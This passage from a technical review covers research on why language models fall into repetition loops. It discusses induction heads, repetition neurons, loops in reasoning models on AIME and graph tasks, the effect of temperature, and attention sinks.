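The models that did stop stopped far too early, so the intervention replaced one failure with another. Halving the heads' output wasn't enough, which suggests either that induction heads are stronger than repetition requires or that other components help sustain it. Wang and colleagues don't report the effect of scaling down an equal number of other heads, which would help decide between these explanations.

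The user asked for the repetition in this loop, and the model failed to stop. We would expect copying heads to play a part in any task that consists of copying, so loops that nobody asked for are a harder test of the theory.

### Neurons that respond to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied unrequested loops, focusing on neurons in the MLP layers instead of attention heads. They had four small models, three English and one Japanese, generate ten random tokens and then continue greedily, and kept 1,000 looping texts per model. They counted a text as looping if a sequence of ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within a span of 100 tokens, and took the start of the second appearance as the loop's onset.

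For each neuron $n$, they averaged its activation over the 30 tokens before the onset, $a_n$, and over the 30 tokens from the onset onwards, $\bar{a}_n$. The difference ranks the neurons:

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n - a_n$$

Most neurons' activation hardly changed, but a small number became much more active. In Gemma-2B, the activation of the top four neurons kept rising as the repetition continued. The highest-ranking neurons were most common in the last layer, with a second, smaller cluster in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect the repetition and those in the last layer make the model continue it.

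The ranking alone can't distinguish neurons that cause a loop from neurons that only respond to one. So the researchers took 100 new looping texts per model and set the top neurons to zero from the point where each loop began. This reduced the number of texts that looped by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Setting random neurons to zero had a smaller effect. The text stayed grammatical, and perplexity did not rise much.

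They also tried the reverse, adding 1 to the activations of these neurons in texts that did not loop, and more of the texts became repetitive. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sink drains. It finished its current sentence normally, then repeatedly reproduced sentences from before the intervention. The neurons therefore seem to promote copying earlier text, not just producing tokens that are easy to repeat. But activating random neurons also produced many loops, so a model may start repeating itself whenever something disturbs its hidden states enough.

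Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the looping and ask what causes the other 70%. Most of the loops remained when these neurons were turned off. The estimate could be too low, because other components may take over when the neurons are off. It might also be somewhat too high, since the share depends on how many neurons one removes.

If induction heads activated these neurons directly, one might expect the neurons to be in the same layers as the heads or just after them. In Gemma-2B, the neurons and heads did cluster in some of the same layers, but the largest cluster of neurons was in layer 18 and the largest cluster of heads was in layer 14. Hiraoka and Inui found no strong alignment in Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B. In the early layers, the neurons corresponded better to what they call self-finding heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the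 current token instead of to the token that followed it.

### Switching off heads and neurons together

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested heads and neurons in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. They wanted to see whether they could remove loops without removing in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

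The model received ten labelled examples and had to label one more. In one task, strings such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and strings with no pattern had the label "Bar". The labels are arbitrary, so the model had to infer their meaning from the examples. Other tasks used mirrored strings, or pairs of words such as a fruit followed by an animal. The main measure was recall, here the share of patterned items that the model labelled correctly.

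| Components switched off | Change in recall on patterned items (percentage points, five tasks) | Effect on 100 looping texts |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons, middle layers | −2 to −7 | Fewer loops |
| 250 repetition neurons, last layers | −38 to −68 | Up to 40% fewer loops |
| Top 3% of induction heads (31 heads) | −53 to −77 | Sharp drop in loops |
| Last-layer neurons and induction heads together | More than −90 in three tasks | – |

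Removing the middle-layer neurons reduced repetition and left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Sentiment classification with five examples improved slightly, from 0.889 to 0.896 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and translation scores fell by less than one point. Removing the last-layer neurons did much more damage, lowering scores for translation from Czech by up to 12 points.

Recall on patterned items is an awkward measure because a model that always answered "Bar" would score zero on them and 100% on the rest. In most settings, removing the heads or the neurons raised recall on items without a pattern, so some of the apparent loss of pattern recognition may be a shift towards one answer. Doan and colleagues also saw broken outputs after removing several induction heads, which is a reason to be careful with the largest effects.

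Doan and colleagues explain the combined effect as a cascade, in which induction heads detect the repetition and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce it. The joint ablation doesn't really support this. If the heads acted only through those neurons, removing the heads as well as the neurons would add little damage. But removing both did more damage than removing either alone, which fits better with heads and neurons acting through at least partly separate routes. A direct test would be to switch off the heads and see whether the neurons still become active when text repeats. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that tracing activations this way would help confirm the roles they assign.

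Two of their results on looping text also count against a simple explanation based on induction heads. Switching off randomly chosen heads reduced repetition somewhat. Removing the top 3% of induction heads reduced it sharply, but removing more of them brought it back.

### The same loop from different mechanisms

The main evidence that no single mechanism explains every loop is Mahaut and Franzon's comparison of identical loops from natural text and from copying prompts. Besides finding differences in confidence and attention heads, they tested how stable the two kinds of loop were by replacing greedy decoding with nucleus sampling. When the prompt already contained several rounds of the loop, sampling did not reliably end the repetition in either condition. The model usually kept repeating the same text in the copying condition, but in the natural condition it often settled on repeating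 a different phrase. The natural loops therefore depended less on their exact wording. This is hard to explain if a copying circuit alone produces them, because such a circuit should keep reproducing whatever phrase is in the context.

Mahaut and Franzon follow the two kinds of loop through training in the revised version of their paper. Copying loops rely on a dedicated set of attention heads that specialise gradually. Natural loops appear early, and the researchers found no defined circuit behind them. If models loop before their copying heads have specialised, those heads can't be necessary for looping in general.

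The interpretation of natural loops changed considerably between the two versions. The first suggested that the model drew on broad information from the context, with many heads reinforcing the choice of each token. The revised version reports that the model directs an unusually large share of attention to uninformative tokens during natural loops, and suggests that it falls back on repetition when it can't retrieve anything relevant from the context. This would explain why the smallest and weakest Pythia model looped most often, after 99% of the natural prompts, compared with roughly 83% for the two larger ones.

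It would not explain everything, because the model with 6.9 billion parameters looped about as often as the one with 1.4 billion. The finding of "no defined circuit" is also weak, since a mechanism spread thinly over many heads would look much the same as no mechanism.

The first version also reports that in later rounds, confidence was high in both conditions and the activity of the heads became more alike. This may connect the two kinds of loop, since a loop might begin as a fallback and continue as copying once there are enough rounds to copy from. If so, switching off copying components after the onset could end some loops that those components did not start.

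### When removing induction heads adds repetition

An independent researcher found that switching off the six strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small made its output more repetitive, which seems to contradict the whole account. The rate of repeated tokens within short windows of text rose by 0.31 on average, whereas switching off other heads lowered it by 0.02. For the prompt "The capital of India is", the intact model's top prediction was "home", and the altered model's was "India". GPT-2 medium showed a similar but smaller effect.

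The two sets of results measure different things. Doan and colleagues waited until a loop had begun and then checked whether it continued. The GPT-2 experiment removed the heads from the start and counted reused tokens, whether or not they formed a loop. By this measure, "The capital of India is India" is repetitive even though it contains no copied phrase.

The effect of removing induction heads could depend heavily on whether a loop has already started. Before a loop starts, these heads help the model use its context, for example to recall which surname went with which first name. Without them, the model has less information to use and may fall back on words that are merely nearby. Language models tend to give higher scores to any token already in the context, even a random one, without needing a matching sequence. Once a loop is running, the same heads find a match at every step, so removing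 them weakens the support for the next copy. This fits the idea of natural loops as a fallback, though neither experiment was designed to test it.

Which heads are removed may also matter. Şahin and colleagues report on their project page that, even in an ordinarily trained model, two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token to be copied. Removing heads by this score may therefore remove some that suppress copying along with those that promote it, which might contribute to the rebound Doan and colleagues saw when they removed more heads.

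The number of heads removed doesn't by itself explain why the results differ. In GPT-2 small, repetition peaked after the removal of about four of the 144 heads (roughly 3%) and then declined. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top 3% of heads produced the sharp drop, and repetition rose afterwards. The cleanest test would switch off the same heads in the same model, at the start of some runs and at the onset of a loop in others, and count the loops in both.

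### Training a model with less reason to copy

Ablation shows the effect of removing a component that a trained model relies on. Şahin and colleagues instead trained a model in a way that put little pressure on it to develop that component. Their method, Hapax, is named after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model trains on ordinary text, but the loss excludes every token that the model could have predicted correctly by copying. Specifically, the loss excludes position $j$ if the pair $(x_{j-1}, x_j)$ has already occurred in the same context.

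They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text, one normally and one with Hapax. At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's. A control run that ignored the same number of positions at random shows that the drop was not simply the result of less training. After 5,000 steps, the normal model copied correctly 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the Hapax model 13.3%.

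The induction circuit was also weaker inside the Hapax model. According to the project page, 12 of the normal model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with only one in the Hapax model. Six of the Hapax model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token to be copied.

Some matching survived, perhaps because half of the circuit needs almost no training. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing a previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is still very low, but the heads that responded were among those that later became the strongest matching heads in the normal model.

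Hapax is closer to training against copying than to just removing the incentive to copy. Suppose "Ada" was followed by "Quill" earlier in the text and now appears again. The model's prediction of the next token counts toward the loss only if that token isn't "Quill". So whenever a token recurs, the model learns only from cases in which copying would have been wrong. This probably explains the heads that suppress copying, and why the model became worse at continuing repeated natural text as training went on.

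The Hapax model still learned in context, even though it rarely copied. On 34 tasks whose answers did not appear among the examples, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. It usually did worse than the normal model on tasks that required picking the answer out of the prompt. A model that rarely copies would presumably be poor at quoting a document or reusing a variable name, so suppressing copying isn't an obvious way to make a better product.

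The Hapax model's text seems to loop less, but the evidence is indirect. In the first version of the paper, Şahin and colleagues had both models continue 20-token openings for up to 128 tokens, and another language model rated the fluency. It rated the normal model's text not fluent in 84% of cases, and gave the Hapax model the middle rating, "somewhat fluent", about 70% more often. In the published examples, the normal model soon starts repeating itself, while the Hapax model continues the story. But fluency ratings don't measure how often the text loops, or whether the remaining loops are the natural kind that Mahaut and Franzon describe. Counting the loops in both models' text would be fairly easy, since Şahin and colleagues have released the weights.

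## Why reasoning models get stuck in loops

Induction heads explain how a model copies earlier text, but not why it returns to that text instead of writing something new. Reasoning models have made this question more pressing. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought, a working draft for trying out and checking ideas, before the final answer.

Loops had become less of a problem in ordinary chatbots as models grew and fine-tuning data improved, but they returned with reasoning models. Microsoft's Phi-4 rarely loops on competition mathematics, while Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft made by training Phi-4 on chains of thought, loops in 43% of its responses under greedy decoding.

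Reasoning models probably get stuck in loops partly because of their training text. Chains of thought often return to something already written, such as by restating the problem, rechecking a sum, or dropping an approach and starting again. These steps are useful in moderation, but because they fit almost anywhere, a model that has learned them always has a plausible next step that makes no progress.

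### Loops on competition problems

In December 2025, Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on two years of the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. For each of the 60 problems, they drew 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens at each of six temperatures.

Their criterion for a loop, a 30-token sequence that appears at least 20 times, is deliberately strict. When they relaxed it to 10 tokens and 10 appearances, one model's looping rate rose from 30% to 84%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a long algebraic expression that the solution used repeatedly.

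| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The developers of the OpenThinker3 models trained them to imitate the chains of thought of a teacher model, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often, so the gap between 30% and 4% must come from errors in what the student learned, though it doesn't show which errors matter. Size can't be the only factor, because the two models with 1.5 billion parameters differ by 46 percentage points in how often they loop.

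Reasoning models also tend to loop more on harder problems. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models, however, looped more on easy problems, because they often got stuck after finding the answer, repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

### How an easy step can beat the right one

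Suppose a model is partway through a proof. At such points in the training text, the writer usually takes the right next step but sometimes restates a known fact. Restating is easy to learn because it suits almost any context, whereas the right step depends on details the model may be unable to use. Pipis and colleagues prove that such a model can end up choosing the restatement under greedy decoding, even though the right step was more common in the training text.

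Their Proposition 3.1 assumes $n$ equally common kinds of context. In contexts of kind $i$, the training text takes the right step $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and the easy step $a_0$ with probability $p$. The model can't tell the kinds apart, so it must use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them. Training minimises the average loss:

$$L = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

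The probabilities must add up to one. At the minimum under that constraint, shifting a little probability from one step to another can't reduce the loss, so all the slopes equal a common value $\mu$:

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \mu, \qquad \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} = \mu$$

Solving for the probabilities and adding them up gives $(p + 1 - p)/\mu = 1$, so $\mu = 1$. The result is

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

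If the restatement has probability $p = 0.3$ and the model can't distinguish between two candidate steps, each candidate gets 0.35. Greedy decoding picks one of them and the proof moves on, though the step may be wrong. With three candidates, each gets about 0.23, so greedy decoding picks the restatement. It does so whenever the number of candidates $n$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, which is about 2.3 here. If the restatement adds nothing that helps the model distinguish the contexts, restating the fact is again the most likely step, and the model repeats it.

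In this example, the model gives restating a probability equal to its share in the training text, and the candidate steps together still have 0.7. But that 0.7 is split between several steps, and greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, which is restating. Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion".

A real model differs from the proposition because greedy decoding chooses individual tokens rather than whole steps. If all three candidates began with "So" and the restatement began with "Wait", "So" would have a probability of 0.7 and the model would move on. The argument works best when the candidates begin with different tokens.

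In one AIME problem, twelve letters are paired at random, each pair is written in alphabetical order, and the resulting words are sorted. The smaller OpenThinker3 model counted the pairings correctly, then kept repeating that each word is a sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues cut its draft just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there, 50 times each at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, used as a judge, identified a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. This fits the proposition, but nobody has measured how a real model divides its probability among the possible next steps.

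### A test on star-shaped graphs

To test the mechanism, Pipis and colleagues trained transformers with 85 million parameters on small graphs, where progress can be defined exactly. Each graph has a start node that leads to a root, from which five separate paths lead to five endpoints. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out a walk from start to goal. In the training walks, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

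The only hard choice is at the root, where the model has to work out which of the five paths ends at the goal. Every other node has a single way forward, which the model can look up in the list. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan had already shown that transformers trained to predict the next token fail to learn the choice at the root. The proposition then predicts a probability of 0.14 for each path and 0.3 for going back.

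When the paths were four steps long, the greedy model bounced back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, below the 20% expected from picking a path at random. When the paths were two steps long, the model learned which path to take at the root and stopped looping.

Reducing a model's capacity led to looping, just as making the problem harder did. On a slightly harder version of the short-path task, a 12-layer model never looped under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer model returned to the start about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer model about 53 times. The two small models also gave the jump back to the start more than its 0.3 share of probability, which the proposition doesn't predict. Small models may therefore give easy steps too much probability and also spread their probability too thinly over the hard ones.

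These training experiments change one factor at a time, so they are strong evidence that difficulty can cause loops. They don't show how many loops in real reasoning models start this way. After Taehyun Kim pointed out an error in the handling of padding tokens, Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models. Some numbers changed, but the main conclusions held.

### Returning to the same mistake

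A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training walk followed one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end. If the path was wrong, the walk returned to the start and a path was again chosen at random. The correct probability for each path is therefore 0.2. The model learned probabilities close to this, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, however small its lead. On average, the model took its most-used path almost 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

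The second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits to the root, whereas we would expect about 20% if the rankings on different visits were unrelated. Greedy decoding never takes this path, so its stability suggests that the model was not just copying its own earlier choices.

"Error" is a slightly misleading word here, because even a model that had learned exactly 0.2 for each path would loop if it broke ties by always picking the same path. The deeper problem is that the training walks didn't teach the model to avoid a path that had already failed. When Pipis and colleagues changed the walks to slightly favour untried paths, the greedy model always reached the goal and never took the same path twice.

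When the correct path is hard to identify, a model can give a failed path a higher probability than an untried one. In a version with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. After trying a wrong path and coming back, the model can recognise that path and give it its training probability of 0.125. If it can't tell the other nine apart, they share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. The failed path is then the most probable choice. Greedy decoding reached the goal in only 15% of cases.

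The smaller OpenThinker3 model got stuck in a similar way on an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It left the last digit out of one of its sums, reached a contradiction, then started again and repeated the same mistake about five more times. Continuing from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7, its teacher recovered in all 50 continuations, compared with 19 of 50 for the smaller model.

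This pattern seems common in failed attempts. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed chains of thought on AIME 2025 problems and found that a substantial fraction kept resuming from a step the model had already identified as wrong. This happened with both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, but less often in larger models.

### What a higher temperature changes

Developers usually recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). In the example with three candidate steps, the model restates the fact about 80% of the time at temperature 0.1. At temperature 1, it does so about 30% of the time, so the loop soon ends.

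Sampling at temperature 1 ends the loop, but the right step still has a probability of only 0.23, whereas it appears 70% of the time in the training text. If every wrong step eventually leads back to the same decision, the model needs 4.3 attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for a perfect learner, so it still generates a lot of unnecessary text.

Pipis and colleagues saw the same thing on the star graphs. They trained a model on walks that sometimes tried a wrong path, then ran it at temperature 1. Its walks averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and 72% reached the goal within the length limit. The OpenThinker3 students also still wrote longer responses than their teacher at temperatures where loops had almost disappeared. But in the version with five equally good paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 were as short as the ideal ones, so raising the temperature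 is a reasonable fix when the errors are small.

If temperature mainly hides loops, a model that no longer loops should do better at low temperature. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, provides a test. Its method finds the token that begins the first repeat in a loop and trains the model to prefer up to 20 alternatives at that one position.

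Under greedy decoding, the share of looping responses fell from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model released in 2026, and from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's own LFM2.5-2.6B. Both models scored higher on benchmarks afterwards and now did best close to temperature zero. At least for these two models, the usual advice to sample at a higher temperature seems to have been mostly a way to avoid loops.

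The temperature needed to escape a loop also depends on how long the model may keep writing. Suppose that the repeated token's logit is higher than its closest rival's by a gap $\Delta$ that has stopped growing. Ignoring other tokens, the chance of leaving the loop at any one token is about $e^{-\Delta/T}$, so we can expect one escape within $N$ tokens when

$$T \approx \frac{\Delta}{\ln N}$$

With a gap of 7, this temperature is about 1.0 for 1,000 tokens and 0.68 for 30,000. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found this relationship in GPT-2 and Pythia. He also tested Qwen3-0.6B on grade-school mathematics with a fixed length limit. Accuracy peaked at 0.6, the developer's recommended temperature. At lower temperatures, the model kept reworking the same step until it reached the limit.

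### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced LoopBench, a benchmark that, unlike AIME problems, is designed to cause loops. It has 700 tasks, 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds require long arithmetic, such as dividing 1 by 193 to 250 decimal places. The other four require keeping track of many dependent steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is lying.

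In this study, a numerical loop is a string of digits that repeats for more than 500 tokens, and a statement loop is a repetition of whole sentences. The table shows results for some of the models. The open models ran at temperature 0.6, and the two commercial models, Claude and Gemini, ran at their default settings.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
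| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Before fine-tuning | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary chatbot | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | Reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |
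| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | Reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occur in every type of model, but statement loops occur mostly in open reasoning models. This supports the idea that models learn the steps repeated in statement loops by training on chains of thought. However, the comparison is between finished models, which also differ in other ways.

The rates for numerical loops should be read with some caution, because the correct answer to an arithmetic problem can itself be repetitive. One published task is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros. In a model that uses one token per digit, those zeros would count as a numerical loop.

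Temperature had a large effect on statement loops. In the 7B DeepSeek model, the rate fell from 61% at temperature 0.1 to 4% at temperature 1. Its numerical loops only halved, from 31% to 15%, and in Phi-4-reasoning they rose from 20% to 39%. Duan and colleagues changed other sampling settings along with the temperature and applied a mild repetition penalty to all the open models. Their rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of Pipis and colleagues, who used no penalty.

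The two papers' results on model size largely agree for statement loops, in which a model repeats sentences. These loops are closer to what Pipis and colleagues studied, and in Duan and colleagues' results they become less common with size in both the DeepSeek and the Qwen3 families. Duan and colleagues report no significant link between size and looping overall, and conclude that limited capacity isn't the cause. But their total also includes numerical loops, which increase with size in Qwen3 and hide the trend.

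The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025 and now have stronger successors. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (September 2026) found that a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, still looped in long chains of thought in several languages and repeated itself most on the tasks where it performed worst. Another small model with the same context length kept its reasoning short on easy tasks, so allowing long chains of thought doesn't inevitably cause looping.

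### Repeating an idea before repeating the words

Before a sentence loop starts, the model often repeats itself in different words. Duan and colleagues averaged the last-layer hidden states over each sentence and grouped the sentences by similarity into 200 clusters. In the examples they plotted, the text began to cycle through the same few clusters well before any sentence repeated exactly. One cluster contained "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", which serve much the same purpose.

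This order of events fits the idea that loops start when the model can't find the next step. It also makes it less likely that verbatim copying starts sentence loops, since at first there are no repeated sentences to copy. But the evidence is correlational and consists mainly of individual cases from two models. Clusters of hidden states are also only a rough measure of meaning.

Duan and colleagues go further, concluding that words such as "Wait" and "But" drive the model into a loop by taking up too much of its attention. These words appear where the model's entropy is high, meaning that its probability is spread over many possible next tokens. When they compared 50 looping responses with 50 normal ones, such words were most frequent, and received the most attention from later tokens, just before a loop began. But a model that is stuck for some other reason would also write "Wait" a lot.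 To separate the two explanations, one would have to block the words, or the attention to them, and see whether the loops stopped.

Two later results make it hard to blame "Wait" for most loops. Liquid AI found that "the" began 11.4% of the loops in LFM2.5-2.6B, more than any other token, while "Wait" began 2.6% and "But" 2.5%. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes small models trained on chains of thought from which a filter had removed the "Wait" passages. One of them correctly worked out that 220 and 284 are amicable numbers (each is the sum of the other's proper divisors), then alternated between the two facts forever. The paper argues that the model could have caught the problem if it had learned to stop and check. The filter also removed other text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing "Wait", but it shows that a model can loop without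 such words.

Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to where the model directs its attention. A plot of attention against position is roughly V-shaped, with peaks at the attention sinks at the start of the text and over the most recent 128 tokens or so. Once the recent text consists of repetitions, the model draws mostly on them, which makes the next repetition more likely. The share of attention on the repeated tokens rises as the loop continues.

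This evidence is also correlational, because Duan and colleagues did not alter the attention to see whether loops ended. The V shape also appears during normal writing, so it can't by itself distinguish a loop from ordinary text. Induction heads would attend more to recent text once it contained matches for the current token, so the rising attention may be a sign of copying rather than a separate mechanism.

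### Starting a loop and staying in one

Pipis and colleagues mainly explain why a loop starts, while the attention account by Duan and colleagues mainly explains why it continues. The two accounts are compatible, because when the right step is hard to identify, we would expect what Duan and colleagues call an impasse, where the model can't solve the problem but doesn't stop.

Larger reasoning models loop less often, yet Farid found that larger GPT-2 and Pythia models need a higher temperature to leave the same kind of loop. One possible explanation is that a larger model is less likely to enter a loop but more confident in continuing one. This is uncertain because the two results come from very different models.

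One of the AIME drafts shows how a loop can come to depend on the text already written. After recovering from its repeated contradiction in the divisibility problem, the smaller OpenThinker3 model got stuck again while listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. The teacher had recovered easily from the earlier point in the draft, but all five of its greedy continuations from this later point fell into the same loop. By then the draft contained many rounds of failed reasoning, which may have been enough to make the teacher loop even though it wouldn't have written them itself.

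Pipis and colleagues reproduced this growing confidence on the star graphs. Normally, the model's probability of going back to the start stayed about the same or fell as a loop continued. When they replaced one training walk in a thousand with one that only looped, the new model's probability rose towards 1 with each round. So even a very small amount of repetitive training text can make loops self-reinforcing, though something else may start them.

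If the loop is stored in the text, changing the text should help. Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" into responses that were already looping. Depending on the model, 58% to 82% of the responses then finished their chain of thought within 4,000 tokens, a high rate for loops that the paper calls "nearly inescapable". The answers may still have been wrong, and without a comparison using an unrelated sentence, we can't tell whether the instruction helped or any interruption would have worked.

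Liquid AI's training method works on the start of the loop instead, and its success shows that a single token choice can decide whether a model enters one. But the method doesn't give the model the step it was missing. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* applied the same method to Qwen3.5-4B and tested the model on 400 prompts. The trained model produced no detectable loops, but only 189 of its responses ended on their own, up from 95 before training. The rest ran until they reached the length limit.

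Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, might do more to address the missing step. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, from January 2026, the loop rate was 15.0% after training on example responses, 4.3% after training on preferences between responses, and 0.4% after reinforcement learning. The figures don't show which part of each stage was responsible. But a small amount of reinforcement learning made almost no difference to Phi-4-reasoning, whose loop rate on AIME went from 43% to 45%.

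In November 2026, developers were still using a separate training stage to address loops. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-language models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, all of which went through the kind of single-token training that Liquid AI used. Jais 3 builds on models whose developers had used this training only on the small ones, to remove repetition.

Google's Gemma 4 models, released in 2026, provide the clearest sign that a model can stop repeating itself and still be stuck. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tested them on requests for long factual lists, such as every episode of the television series *The Wire*. Changing a few neurons or other components reduced the number of loops from 46 to 12 in 384 responses to prompts that hadn't been used to choose the changes.

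When the researchers allowed longer responses, the two larger models often corrected themselves endlessly instead. The 31-billion-parameter model wrote thousands of tokens about one episode's title, proposing it, rejecting it and starting the list again. The researchers suspect that the model didn't know the title, and no change to its repetition mechanism could supply it. The loop detector didn't count some of these responses because they never settled into repeating the same words.

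## Attention sinks and the failure to repeat a single word

A model can also fail by repeating too little. When a user asks them to repeat one word over and over, some models comply for a while, then drop the word and write about something else. This is puzzling because induction heads and self-reinforcement should both make another copy more likely. Milad Nasr and colleagues first described the failure in 2023. It has also exposed passages from models' training data. Yona and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of the failure, but they could not explain why it exposes training data.

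One explanation for this failure depends on attention sinks, which are uninformative tokens (usually the first) that receive much of the model's attention. Models trained in the usual way nearly always develop a sink, and a long run of identical tokens can create hundreds of false ones.

### Why softmax attention favours a sink

An attention head might help a model close brackets by finding the latest open one. Most sentences contain no open bracket, but the head's attention weights must still sum to one. If it scores 100 earlier tokens equally, it adds the average of 100 irrelevant value vectors to the hidden state.

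With a sink, the head can do almost nothing instead. Suppose the first token always gets a score of 8 and the other 100 tokens get 0. The first token's share is then

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+100}\approx 0.97$$

If the first token also has a very short value vector, the head's output is close to zero. The head attends to this sink by default, but a real match can override it. When an open bracket appears with a score of 10, it takes 88% of the attention and the sink's share falls to 12%.

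Gu, Pang and colleagues found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) that the first token's value vector in Llama-3-8B was much shorter than average. Its key was also short, but it attracted attention because it pointed in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

They also trained models with sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight between zero and one but, unlike softmax, doesn't require the weights to sum to one. No sinks emerged in models with up to a billion parameters, so the sum-to-one rule probably at least partly causes sinks. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, also saw much weaker sinks with sigmoid attention, but their sigmoid model learned more slowly and predicted new text worse than the softmax version.

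### From a memory problem to a general pattern

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink in 2023, while trying to let models process very long text with limited memory. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A simple way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that this worked until the first few tokens fell out of the cache, when perplexity jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens in the cache along with the recent ones brought perplexity back down.

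The bracket example suggests why such uninformative tokens matter. Removing the sink raises the other 100 tokens' combined share of the attention from 3% to 100%, so the head adds about 30 times as much irrelevant information. This happens in many heads at once.

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations. In the middle layers of a model, a few numbers in the hidden states of a few tokens are several orders of magnitude larger than typical values. These tokens are nearly always the first token or delimiters such as full stops and newlines, which also tend to become sinks.

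Gu and colleagues then showed that sinks are widespread, appearing even in models with as few as 14 million parameters. In the models they trained themselves, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. The sink's position can change with the training data. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink moved mostly to the second token.

The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink on the first token in 64-token sequences. A head counts as having a sink if it gives that token more than 30% of its attention on average.

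| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Meaningless text leaves the sink in place, but repetition removes it from three of the four models. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors, and if the vectors are identical, the average is that same vector whatever the weights. In Mistral and Llama, every copy of the token therefore has the same hidden state as the first copy in every layer. All the copies have massive activations, and the attention spreads out over them. GPT-2 keeps its sink because it adds a separate learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, so its copies are never quite identical.

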